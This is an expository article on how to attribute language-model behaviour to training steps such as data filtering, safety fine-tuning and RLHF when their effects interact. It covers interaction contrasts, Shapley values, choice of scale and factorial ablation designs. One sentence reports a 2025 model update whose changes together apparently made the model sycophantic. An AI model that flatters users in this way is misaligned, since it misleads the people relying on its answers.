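# Attributing model behaviour to training interventions when their effects do not add up

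## Training interventions and what it means for effects to add

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on the many choices its developers made while training it. A *training intervention* is a deliberate change to the training, such as removing toxic pages from the data or adding a reward for polite answers. A model's *recipe* is the full list of its interventions, with their order and settings. *Attribution* means assigning a measured behaviour (the *outcome*, for example the percentage of replies that are toxic) to particular interventions or training data. Most attribution methods return one score per intervention or per training example. These scores sum to the behaviour only if the effects themselves do, and in a recipe with several steps they may not.

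### The steps of a recipe

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights using an enormous body of text, so that each next token (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses this as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues with executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar year 2009. A model that has gone through the later training steps names George W. Bush, adds the dates of his two terms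 and stops.

*Data filtering* removes text before pretraining starts. Older filters matched swear words or web addresses. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a newer kind, in which language models grade documents on five levels of risk. Two scoring methods then run over the corpus, and the pipeline keeps the higher score for each document. This catches more unsafe pages but also removes more harmless ones.

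The training steps after pretraining are called post-training. *Supervised fine-tuning* keeps the next-token objective but trains the network on instructions paired with good responses. *Safety fine-tuning* is the same procedure with examples that show which requests to refuse and which only look dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the version used by Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam. A model receives a written safety policy along with a request and drafts several answers with their reasoning. A judge model discards the drafts that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and another model rewrites the remaining drafts so that they do not simply recite the policy. The developers then train on the rewritten drafts with the policy removed from the prompt. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the fine-tuning data at this stage.

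*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from a fine-tuned model. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) addresses the same optimisation problem without a reward model, by updating the weights directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It also doesn't require generating new answers during fine-tuning (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

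Real recipes run these steps in sequence and sometimes repeat them. The published recipe for *Olmo 3* (2025) has three stages of pretraining before supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, going through each twice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that each stage produced material for the next. For example, the second round of fine-tuning used the best outputs of the first round of reinforcement learning. In such a recipe, the second fine-tuning step would have had different data if the first reinforcement learning step had gone differently, which gives some reason to doubt that each step contributes a fixed amount of its own.

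An attribution also has to specify the outcome, because the same intervention can improve one outcome and worsen another. Reflection tracked two outcomes through Beam's safety training: refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones. Reinforcement learning raised refusal by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance by 10.5%. Later, merging the safety-trained model with one trained for capability lowered refusal by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%.

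### Attribution as a counterfactual claim

A developer who finds racial bias in a finished model needs to attribute it to pretraining or fine-tuning, because the repair differs. Developers also have to decide which training steps to keep in the next recipe, since every step costs money and may have side effects. Auditors want to assign responsibility, which is pressing when one company pretrains a model and another fine-tunes it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give debugging, auditing and accountability as their motives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a more ambitious research programme, which aims to understand the causes of behaviour well enough to shape training beforehand instead of patching the model afterwards.

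All of these uses require a counterfactual. To say that safety fine-tuning caused a model's refusals is to say something about a second model, usually one that nobody has trained, whose recipe lacked the safety fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues state this in the language of potential outcomes, which statisticians use for medical treatments. Let Y(1) be the outcome when a training stage takes place and Y(0) the outcome when its updates do not. The effect of the stage is

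τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Developers observe Y(1) because they have the model, but they must either estimate Y(0) or do another training run to produce it. When Zhang and colleagues did this run, they restarted from the checkpoint saved before the stage in question and ran all the later stages from there.

The formula is ambiguous because "without the stage" can mean several things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an attribution to training data has a definite meaning only once the behaviour, the intervention, and the training process that turns the intervention into another model are specified. They tested this on an image classifier small enough that they could compute the counterfactuals exactly. Removing a training example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the most influential examples, and approximation error could not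 explain the difference. Two attributions can therefore disagree and both be correct, because they measure different effects.

### Two interventions and the interaction contrast

With two interventions there are four recipes to compare. Write y₀₀ for the outcome with neither, y₁₀ for the outcome with the first alone, y₀₁ with the second alone and y₁₁ with both. The effects are *additive* if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones:

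y₁₁ − y₀₀ = (y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₀₁ − y₀₀).

Any departure from this is an *interaction*. Subtracting the right side from the left gives its size, the *interaction contrast*:

I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀.

Medical researchers have long used this quantity. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates it with lung cancer. The risk in its data was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both, so I = 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99 percentage points. Most of an exposed smoker's risk is therefore attributable to the combination rather than to either exposure alone. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* shows that the same expression is used in trials that give patients either, both or neither of two treatments. That design is the closest parallel to testing two training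 interventions.

The contrast can be rearranged as a difference between differences: I = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀). The first bracket is the effect of the first intervention when the second is present, and the other bracket is its effect when the second is absent. If I = 0, these effects are equal and one number describes both. Otherwise the first intervention has two effects, and anyone who reports only one must specify which.

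The invented figures below show toxic replies per 100 prompts for data filtering and safety fine-tuning. In every row, filtering alone reduces the count by 6 and fine-tuning alone reduces it by 10, so the rows differ only in the result of using both.

| Case | Neither | Filtering only | Safety fine-tuning only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 20 | 14 | 10 | 9 | +5 |
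| Complementarity | 20 | 14 | 10 | 1 | −3 |
| Sign change | 20 | 14 | 10 | 12 | +8 |

Someone who had run only the first three recipes could not tell these rows apart. In the second row, the interventions' effects largely overlap. Filtering lowers the toxic rate by 6 points alone, but by only 1 point in a model that also has safety fine-tuning. This is *redundancy*. In the third row, the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is *complementarity*. In the fourth, filtering lowers the toxic rate of a model without safety fine-tuning but raises it, from 10 to 12, in a model with it. Statisticians call this change of sign a crossing interaction.

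The sign of I distinguishes redundancy from complementarity, but distinguishing redundancy from a sign change also requires the size of I. Filtering's effect in the presence of fine-tuning is its effect alone plus the contrast, or −6 + I. A positive I below 6 reduces the benefit, an I of exactly 6 removes it, and an I above 6 turns it into harm. Fine-tuning has a larger effect alone, −10, so its sign would change only if I exceeded 10. In the last row, filtering therefore has a crossing interaction and fine-tuning does not, although I is the same for both.

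The meaning of a positive contrast depends on whether the interventions raise or lower the outcome. Asbestos and smoking both raise a risk, so a positive contrast means that together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Filtering and fine-tuning both lower a harmful rate, so a positive contrast means that together they lower it by less than that sum. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* reverses the sign of the contrast for factors that reduce risk. When one intervention raises the outcome and the other lowers it, neither "redundancy" nor "complementarity" fits well, and it is safer to report all four numbers.

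Redundancy also prevents the separate effects from summing to the effect of the whole recipe. In the second row, the whole recipe removes 11 toxic replies per 100. When each intervention is added to a bare model, filtering removes 6 and fine-tuning removes 10, a total of 16. When each is instead measured by taking it out of the full recipe, filtering accounts for 1 and fine-tuning for 5, a total of 6. The first total is too high by I and the second is too low by I, which is 5 here. Further measurement can't settle which intervention should get credit for these 5 replies per 100, because either one would have removed them without the other.

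### Why additivity is tempting

Assuming that effects add saves a great deal of computing. A developer with ten interventions can then train one baseline and ten variants, or 11 models, instead of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) needed to cover every combination. Lambert reports that single experimental runs in reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Even at the low end, the full set would take more than ten million GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for the whole pretraining of DeepSeek V3. Developers also tend to work on one change at a time and then merge those that helped. OpenAI did this before a 2025 update whose changes had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

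Additive scores are also convenient because they give each intervention one number, which makes interventions easy to rank and their scores easy to sum for a group. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that, with one set of scores computed for a given test question, ranking the training examples and picking the top ones identifies the most influential group of any size. The paper also points out that this rule ignores every interaction between examples. Datamodels, which predict an outcome from the list of included training examples, usually take this additive form.

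Treating effects as additive also has a mathematical justification, at least for small changes. Suppose the two interventions have adjustable doses a and b, such as the share of toxic pages removed and the amount of safety fine-tuning, and that the outcome varies smoothly with both. Near the starting point, the separate effects are roughly proportional to a and to b, while the interaction contrast is roughly proportional to the product ab. Halving both doses therefore roughly halves the separate effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter. For small enough doses, the interaction is negligible compared with the separate effects. This justifies the use of influence functions, which use derivatives at one trained model to estimate the effect of changing the training data.

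A whole training stage is a large intervention, and Zhang and colleagues estimate its effect by adding up first-order estimates for each of its update steps. They also prove a bound on the resulting error. The bound grows with the square of the total change that the stage's steps make, and exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage's first step, so it is tightest for late stages and stable training. When they compared the estimates with actual retraining on a face-recognition dataset, the correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.55 for the first of three stages to 0.84 for the last, as the bound would suggest. On chest X-rays, however, the last stage had the lowest correlation, at 0.74, compared with 0.93 and 0.98 for the earlier two. These figures are encouraging for a method that avoids retraining, but they come from runs that skipped one stage at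 a time, so they do not show whether the effects of two stages add.

Whether effects add is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between pairs of interventions. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a measured example from image generators. Generators whose training data contained no unsafe images produced unsafe output less often than those with 10% unsafe images, by 9.8 percentage points. After further fine-tuning on safe images alone, the gap was 6.9 points. An additive forecast would have kept the gap at 9.8 points, overstating the remaining benefit of filtering by 2.9 points, or about two fifths. The fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate in every condition, so this was not a case of redundancy.

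There are hints that one intervention on a language model can reverse the sign of another's effect. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats gave durable protection against that knowledge. It also cites two studies that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text. When both filtered and unfiltered models had safety fine-tuning, the filtered ones were sometimes less robust to certain attacks. In the notation above, y₁₁ was worse than y₀₁. Whether filtering's effect had changed sign depends on how y₁₀ compares with y₀₀, which come from attacking the same models before any safety fine-tuning.

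## Choosing the comparison and the scale before measuring

A developer who has run all four recipes and knows every rate exactly can still give several correct answers to the question of how much filtering contributed. The answer depends on which models the developer compares and in what units. It is better to choose both before measuring, since anyone who has seen the results can pick the number that suits them.

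### Removing an intervention or adding it

Suppose 40% of a model's replies to a set of risky prompts are harmful when its recipe includes neither data filtering nor safety training. With either or both, the rate is 2%. Removing filtering from the full recipe doesn't change the rate, so its *leave-one-out effect* is 0. Adding filtering to the bare recipe lowers the rate by 38 percentage points. The same is true of safety training. As in the earlier case of redundancy, neither pair of effects sums to the combined effect of −38 points. The leave-one-out effects sum to 0, and the effects of adding each intervention alone sum to −76.

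The 0 is the right number for a developer who already has safety training and is deciding whether to keep the filter. The two zeros justify removing only one of the interventions, because dropping both gives a model with a 40% rate. The −38 is the right number for a developer starting from a bare recipe and choosing a first intervention. It also roughly estimates the filter's value as a backup in case a customer's later fine-tuning undoes the safety training.

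*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) draws on social-science research which found that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. "How much did filtering contribute?" could therefore mean "Why 2% rather than 40%?" or "Why 2% rather than the rate without the filter?" The unfiltered alternative also needs to be specified, because that model could train on more text than the filtered one, or on the same amount with toxic pages in place of harmless ones. These baselines may differ in capability as well as toxicity.

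Published methods use different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues estimate the leave-one-out effect of each stage, so a perfect estimate would give two redundant stages zero each. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which studies the mix of languages in pretraining data, would need 2ᴷ − 1 pretrained models to compare every combination of K languages, so it instead adds up how much each language reduced the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) at each step of one actual run. These totals describe that run and might not match the effect of pretraining a model without one of the languages.

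The comparison also has to specify when in training to measure and on what size of model. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports training on all 256 combinations of eight groups of arithmetic examples, with three random seeds, and testing every second epoch. The groups that matched the test problems became dominant only later in training, and some pairwise interactions changed sign during training. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components of agent scaffolding, the instructions and software around a model that let it act. Its finding about interference between components reversed between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Scaffolding is not training, but this result is a reason to be careful about assuming that an interaction found in a small model will hold in a large one.

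### Overdetermination

Philosophers call it *overdetermination* when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Such cases are a problem for the simplest counterfactual test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By that test, neither filtering nor safety training caused the low rate in the example, although the two together clearly did.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an 11–0 election. No single vote is decisive, as each winning vote would be in a 6–5 election, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped. They define a voter's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the voter decisive. Each of the winner's supporters has degree 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where five other votes would have to switch. For the redundant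 recipe, if the outcome is a harmful rate below 5%, one change, removing safety training, makes filtering decisive. Filtering therefore has degree 1/2, and so does safety training. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility. The degrees are not shares of the outcome, however, because they need not sum to 1. In the 11–0 election they sum to 11/6.

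In a harder case, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. As in the redundant recipe, either throw is enough to break the bottle, and the second adds nothing. Yet most people would say Suzy broke it. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, but only after they add variables that record which rock hits. Cases like this, where one cause pre-empts another, led the philosopher David Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory of causation fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

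It is unclear which intervention corresponds to Suzy. Filtering comes first in training, and the rate was already 2% before safety training began, which favours filtering. But when the model replies, a refusal learned in safety training may take effect before the model's ignorance of toxic text makes any difference. The four rates are the same in either case, so deciding which intervention is Suzy requires evidence about how the model produces its replies. The question may also have no determinate answer. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and applies the idea to symmetric overdetermination. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins with a contrasting case, a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physicists can say which force contributes more because each force law gives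 a component of the acceleration and these components add, unlike the effects of redundant interventions.

An auditor may instead want to assign *blame*, which Chockler and Halpern distinguish from responsibility. They define it as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what the agent knew or ought to have known. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame for it if the side effect was unknown. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes another company's model may share responsibility for a harmful behaviour that it had no way to foresee.

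### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For an intervention i in a set N of n interventions it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the change in the outcome, relative to the bare recipe, when developers use exactly the interventions in S. The factor in the first bracket is the proportion of all n! orderings in which the members of S come first and i comes next. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds, over every order in which someone could assemble the list. (These orders are a device for averaging. They need not be orders in which anyone could train.) In the redundant example, filtering adds −38 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second,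 which gives −19. Safety training also gets −19, and the two sum to the −38 that the whole recipe achieves.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the values sum to v(N), the effect of the whole recipe.
- *Symmetry*: two interventions that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- *Dummy*: an intervention that never changes the outcome gets zero.
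- *Linearity*: if an outcome is the sum of two others, such as harmful replies to two sets of prompts, so are its values.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied Shapley values to training data, partly to help decide how to pay the people who supply it. They rejected leave-one-out scores as unfair and found them less useful. In one experiment they took three datasets containing mislabelled examples, trained a different kind of model on each, and inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. Ranking by Shapley value exposed the errors with the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out scores did reasonably well with logistic regression, but with the other two models they were about as good as inspecting at random, probably because other examples in a large dataset can make up for the loss of almost any single one. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*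 (2024) describes the method as increasingly standard for judging data quality, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to the data used to align language models.

The −19 suits a developer who has a fixed total to divide, such as a budget or a payment to data suppliers, and wants equal contributors to receive equal amounts. It does not predict what will happen if someone changes the recipe, since no two of the four models differ by 19 points. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make a similar complaint about ranking the input variables of a regression. A leave-one-out score has a clear meaning, the increase in prediction error when the variable is dropped, but they see no way to interpret a Shapley value of, say, 7.2. They also find the efficiency condition, which requires importance to add up, hard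 to justify when variables interact, and they object that the average gives weight to many submodels that predict badly. Most subsets of a ten-step recipe likewise produce models that nobody would release. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a modified leave-one-out score, while conceding that the ordinary version gives 0 to a perfectly duplicated variable and that users may take this to mean the variable is irrelevant.

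Averaging also hides the interaction, which is the more serious objection for attribution. The table gives three invented cases, with harmful replies in per cent and effects in percentage points. In each case, filtering and safety training have the same effects, so one figure covers both.

| Case | Neither | Either one | Both | Effect alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Interaction contrast |
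|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 40 | 2 | 2 | −38 | 0 | −19 | +38 |
| Additive | 40 | 21 | 2 | −19 | −19 | −19 | 0 |
| Both needed | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 | −38 | −19 | −38 |

In the first case a developer can safely drop one intervention, and in the last, dropping either one brings back the full 40%. The Shapley values are the same in every case. With two interventions, each one's value is its effect alone plus half the interaction contrast, so the interaction is split equally between them and no longer appears separately. Kumar and colleagues point out more generally that a payoff requiring every player is always split evenly. For this reason *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports an averaged interaction contrast alongside its Shapley values.

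*Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) instead gives the interaction its own share. In the smoking and asbestos data, that share is 68% of the excess risk. Shapley values would give smoking 53% and asbestos 47%, which would not show that the combination mattered. Giving the interaction its own share is harder to interpret when the interventions are redundant. In the first row of the table, it gives −38 to each intervention and +38 to their interaction, which is correct as accounting but hard to read as a division of credit.

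Shapley values also depend on how the developer divides the recipe into interventions. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant variable to the list changes the other variables' shares, even if the model behaves identically. Suppose safety training in the redundant example used two datasets, either of which would have been enough. If the developer lists them separately, each of the three interchangeable interventions gets −12.7, and filtering loses a third of its credit only because the list changed. Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal to average only over orders in which causes precede their effects. If the developer allowed only the order in which training took place, filtering would get the whole −38 and safety training nothing.

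Computing exact Shapley values can also take too many evaluations, and the usual shortcuts can measure a different quantity. *Compositional RL* (2026), which scores language models by what they add to a team, defines each model's share by the Shapley value but estimates it by leaving one model out at a time, because this takes n + 1 evaluations for n models instead of 2ⁿ. In the redundant example, that estimate would be 0, while the true value is −19.

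### One set of rates, three verdicts

The choice of units matters as much as the choice of comparison. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up by the same amount from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Initial speed and extra speed therefore interact when the outcome is measured in hours, but not when it is measured in kilometres per hour.

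Now suppose the harmful rate is 40% with neither intervention, 20% with the filter, 10% with safety training and 4% with both. The next table shows these rates on three scales. The *odds* of a harmful reply are its probability divided by the probability of a harmless one, and *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Scale | Neither | Filter | Safety training | Both | Interaction contrast |
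|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 40 | 20 | 10 | 4 | +14 |
| Logarithm of the rate | −0.92 | −1.61 | −2.30 | −3.22 | −0.22 |
| Log-odds | −0.41 | −1.39 | −2.20 | −3.18 | 0 |

In percentage points, the interventions look redundant, because filtering removes 20 points alone but only 6 after safety training. In ratios, they look complementary, because filtering cuts the rate by 50% alone and by 60% after safety training. In log-odds, they do not interact. Filtering multiplies the odds by 3/8 and safety training by 1/6, whether or not the other is used.

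Similarly, the contrast in the lung-cancer data was positive in percentage points, but VanderWeele and Knol calculate that the relative risk from both exposures together was 0.78 times the product of their separate relative risks. They add that if two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale. Saying that two interventions interact without naming a scale therefore tells the reader little more than that both have an effect.

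### Removable and crossing interactions

An interaction is *removable* if some monotone change of scale, one that keeps all the outcomes in the same order, makes the effects add. For the rates of 4, 10, 20 and 40%, the effects add on any scale where the gap between 20 and 40 equals the gap between 4 and 10. Such a scale is easy to find because a monotone scale can stretch or shrink any gap. Log-odds make these two gaps equal, and so do infinitely many other scales. Finding one after seeing the four rates is therefore no evidence about how the interventions work. Additivity is evidence if the developer named the scale beforehand, or if the same scale also makes the effects of many other interventions add.

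No change of scale can remove a *crossing interaction*, in which one intervention reverses the direction of another's effect. In the earlier example of a sign change, filtering lowered the toxic count from 20 to 14 without fine-tuning but raised it from 10 to 12 with fine-tuning. Every increasing scale keeps 14 below 20 and 12 above 10. Crossing interactions occur in practice, and the section on data filtering and post-training describes one from an experiment with toxic pretraining data.

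*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) introduced psychologists to the distinction between removable interactions, which an order-preserving change of scale can eliminate, and nonremovable ones. The paper converts one set of recall probabilities from an imaginary memory experiment into "quality of information" using four different curves. Two of the curves preserve the interaction, one abolishes it and one reverses it. Three decades later, Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year's issues of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as nonremovable. They also surveyed 100 psychology students and staff, of whom four recognised a removable interaction. Harmful-reply rates are proportions, like recall rates, so people who evaluate language models can also mistake a removable interaction for one that holds on every scale.

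Floors and ceilings are common sources of removable interactions. In the example above, safety training alone leaves a rate of 10%, so adding filtering cannot remove the 20 points that filtering removes on its own. Even a rate of 0% with both interventions would have produced a contrast of +10, so 10 of the 14 points were unavoidable given the first three rates.

The redundant example is less clear-cut. Filtering has an effect on its own but exactly none when safety training is present, and this is true on every strictly monotone scale. The interaction is therefore nonremovable in principle, and Loftus groups such cases with the crossing ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues prefer the label "borderline nonremovable", because the classification depends on two rates being exactly equal, and failing to detect a difference near a floor is weak evidence of equality. The measurement itself may even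 create the floor. An automated grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would report roughly 2% for two models whose true rates were 0.3% and 0.03%.

### Probability or log-odds

Probabilities suit decisions about harm because they show how many harmful replies an intervention prevents. If a service handles a million risky requests, filtering prevents 200,000 harmful replies in a model without safety training and 60,000 in a model with it. Whoever pays for the filter needs to know this difference, but the odds multiplier hides it because it is 3/8 in both models. In a medical example from VanderWeele and Knol, a drug raises the chance of cure from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. The ratio is larger in the first group, but 100 doses cure three extra people there and five in the second. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical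 Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote a 2007 guideline for reporting observational studies, which described a consensus that absolute risks are more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. Log-odds also give great weight to changes in tiny rates. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is larger in log-odds than a fall from 40% to 10%, although it prevents 9 harmful replies per 10,000 instead of 3,000.

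Even when effects are measured as changes in probability, the result depends on which probability is used. Suppose that an attacker can try ten times and needs one success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one harmful reply is then 99.4% with neither intervention, 89.3% with the filter, 65.1% with safety training and 33.5% with both. Filtering now removes 10 points alone and 32 points after safety training. The contrast is −21.5, compared with +14 for single replies, so the interventions are complementary against a persistent attacker even though they are redundant against a user who tries once.

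The case for log-odds rests on how language models compute probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a score, or *logit*, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. If a reply depended on a single choice between complying and refusing, the log-odds of complying would equal the difference between two logits. An intervention that shifted this difference by a fixed amount would have the same effect in log-odds at every starting rate, but its effect in percentage points would shrink near 0 and 100%. Logits are therefore a natural scale on which to look for separate mechanisms, and *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) computes its interactions on them. The loss has a similar appeal because it is the negative logarithm of a probability, which for rare replies is almost the log-odds with the sign reversed.

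Real replies contain many tokens, and a measured rate averages over many prompts, so interventions that each shift the log-odds by a constant amount on every prompt may not have additive effects on the log-odds of the average rate. Some evidence from medicine suggests that effects are steadier on ratio scales. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses in which effects varied significantly between studies in 47% of cases when measured as risk differences and 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that the gap may only reflect differences in statistical power.

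Probabilities can reveal something about mechanism too. VanderWeele and Knol point out that additive contrasts sometimes show whether some people would fall ill only if exposed to both causes. A similar argument works for the rates of 40, 20, 10 and 4% if each prompt always gets the same reply and neither intervention ever makes a reply worse. Filtering fixes 20 prompts in 100, safety training fixes 30, and together they fix 36. The contrast of +14 is then the number of prompts that each intervention would fix on its own, minus the number that need both. So at least 14 prompts in every 100 would be fixed by either intervention, even though the effects add perfectly in log-odds.

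Probabilities are the better default for a decision about expected harm, provided that they describe the harm in question. A claim about mechanism needs a stated reason for its scale. If the interaction is removable, meaning that a change of scale can eliminate it, the conclusion depends on how good that reason is. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures and, where possible, the risk in every combination of exposures. For two interventions, this gives four rates, which readers who disagree about the scale can convert themselves.

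## Designing ablations that can detect interactions

An *ablation* is a training run that leaves out or changes a component of the recipe to measure its effect. Developers often train only two or three of the four recipes needed to measure an interaction between two components. Even with all four, random variation between training runs can hide the interaction.

### From 6 runs to 32

Suppose a developer has five interventions and can switch each one on or off. The smallest design removes them one at a time from the full recipe, which takes six runs and gives the leave-one-out effects. Adding them one at a time to the bare recipe also takes six runs and gives each intervention's effect alone. Each design measures every intervention in only one context, so neither can detect an interaction.

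Doing both takes 12 runs. If an intervention has different effects in the two contexts, it interacts with at least one of the others, but we can't tell which from these runs. If the two effects are equal, it may still interact with others, because redundancy with one intervention can cancel complementarity with another.

A 2×2 design tests a pair of interventions by training a model with neither, each alone, and both, while keeping all other interventions fixed. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) comes close to reporting one, for a model that asks questions to uncover hidden disagreement in a conversation. The baseline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 28.0%. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached at most 38.1%, reinforcement learning alone barely improved on the baseline, and the two together reached 51.8%. The interaction contrast is therefore about 14 points or more. A developer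 who tested each stage only on its own would have seen almost no benefit from reinforcement learning and might have dropped it.

Five interventions form ten pairs. The 2×2 designs for these pairs can share runs, so testing all ten takes 16 runs, with one for the bare recipe, five for single interventions and ten for pairs. A *full factorial* design includes every combination, or 2ᵏ recipes for k interventions, which is 32 here. It also measures interactions among three or more interventions. If those higher-order interactions are small, many of the runs may add little information. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calculates that a full design for eight factors has 8 degrees of freedom for main effects, 28 for pairwise interactions and 219 for interactions among three or more factors. A *fractional factorial* design saves runs by including only a balanced selection of the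 combinations.

| Design for five interventions | Runs | Interactions it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 6 | None |
| Add one at a time | 6 | None |
| Both of these | 12 | That an intervention interacts, but not with which other |
| Each alone and every pair | 16 | All ten pairs, with the other three interventions absent |
| Half fraction | 16 | All ten pairs, if higher-order interactions are negligible |
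| Full factorial | 32 | All |

### Aliasing

Running only a fraction of the combinations causes *aliasing*, which means that the developer cannot separate two effects using the chosen runs. The smallest example has three interventions and four runs instead of eight. The developer trains one recipe with all three interventions and three recipes with one each. In the invented figures below, filtering has no effect. Fine-tuning and RLHF are redundant, so using either or both reduces toxic replies from 20 to 8 per 100.

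| Recipe | Filtering | Fine-tuning and RLHF | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | On | Same setting (both on) | 8 |
| Filtering only | On | Same setting (both off) | 20 |
| Fine-tuning only | Off | Different settings | 8 |
| RLHF only | Off | Different settings | 8 |

The average is 14 toxic replies with filtering and 8 without it, so filtering appears to add 6. But the filter is on when fine-tuning and RLHF have the same setting and off when their settings differ, so this difference combines the effect of filtering with the interaction between the other two. Repeating these four recipes would reduce the noise but not separate the two effects. Stat-Ease's *What's Behind Aliasing in Fractional-Factorial Designs* gives an example in which a full eight-run experiment found an effect of −1 for one factor and −21.5 for the interaction of the other two. Half of the same data gave only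 their sum, −22.5.

With five interventions, the aliasing can be much milder. The best half fraction is the 16 recipes that contain one, three or all five interventions. It merges each main effect with the interaction among the other four interventions, and each pairwise interaction with the interaction among the other three. If those higher-order interactions are negligible, the developer can estimate all the main effects and pairwise interactions. Other sets of 16 runs may not allow this. The lecture notes *Fractional factorial designs* describe a 16-run experiment on springs with five factors, A to E, whose designers used the interaction BCDE to choose the runs. That choice merges the B and C interaction with the D and E interaction.

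Sixteen runs also leave no spare data for estimating error. The overall average, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions make 16 unknowns, so the fitted model matches all 16 results exactly, including their noise.

### A half fraction in practice

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied this half fraction to five published improvements to language models. Most of them change the network's design rather than its training data, but the same statistics apply. Each model had about 51 million active parameters and trained on about 300 million tokens. The outcome was loss on held-out text (lower is better). Sengupta trained every recipe twice with different *seeds*, which set the random initial weights and, in this study, which portion of the data a run used.

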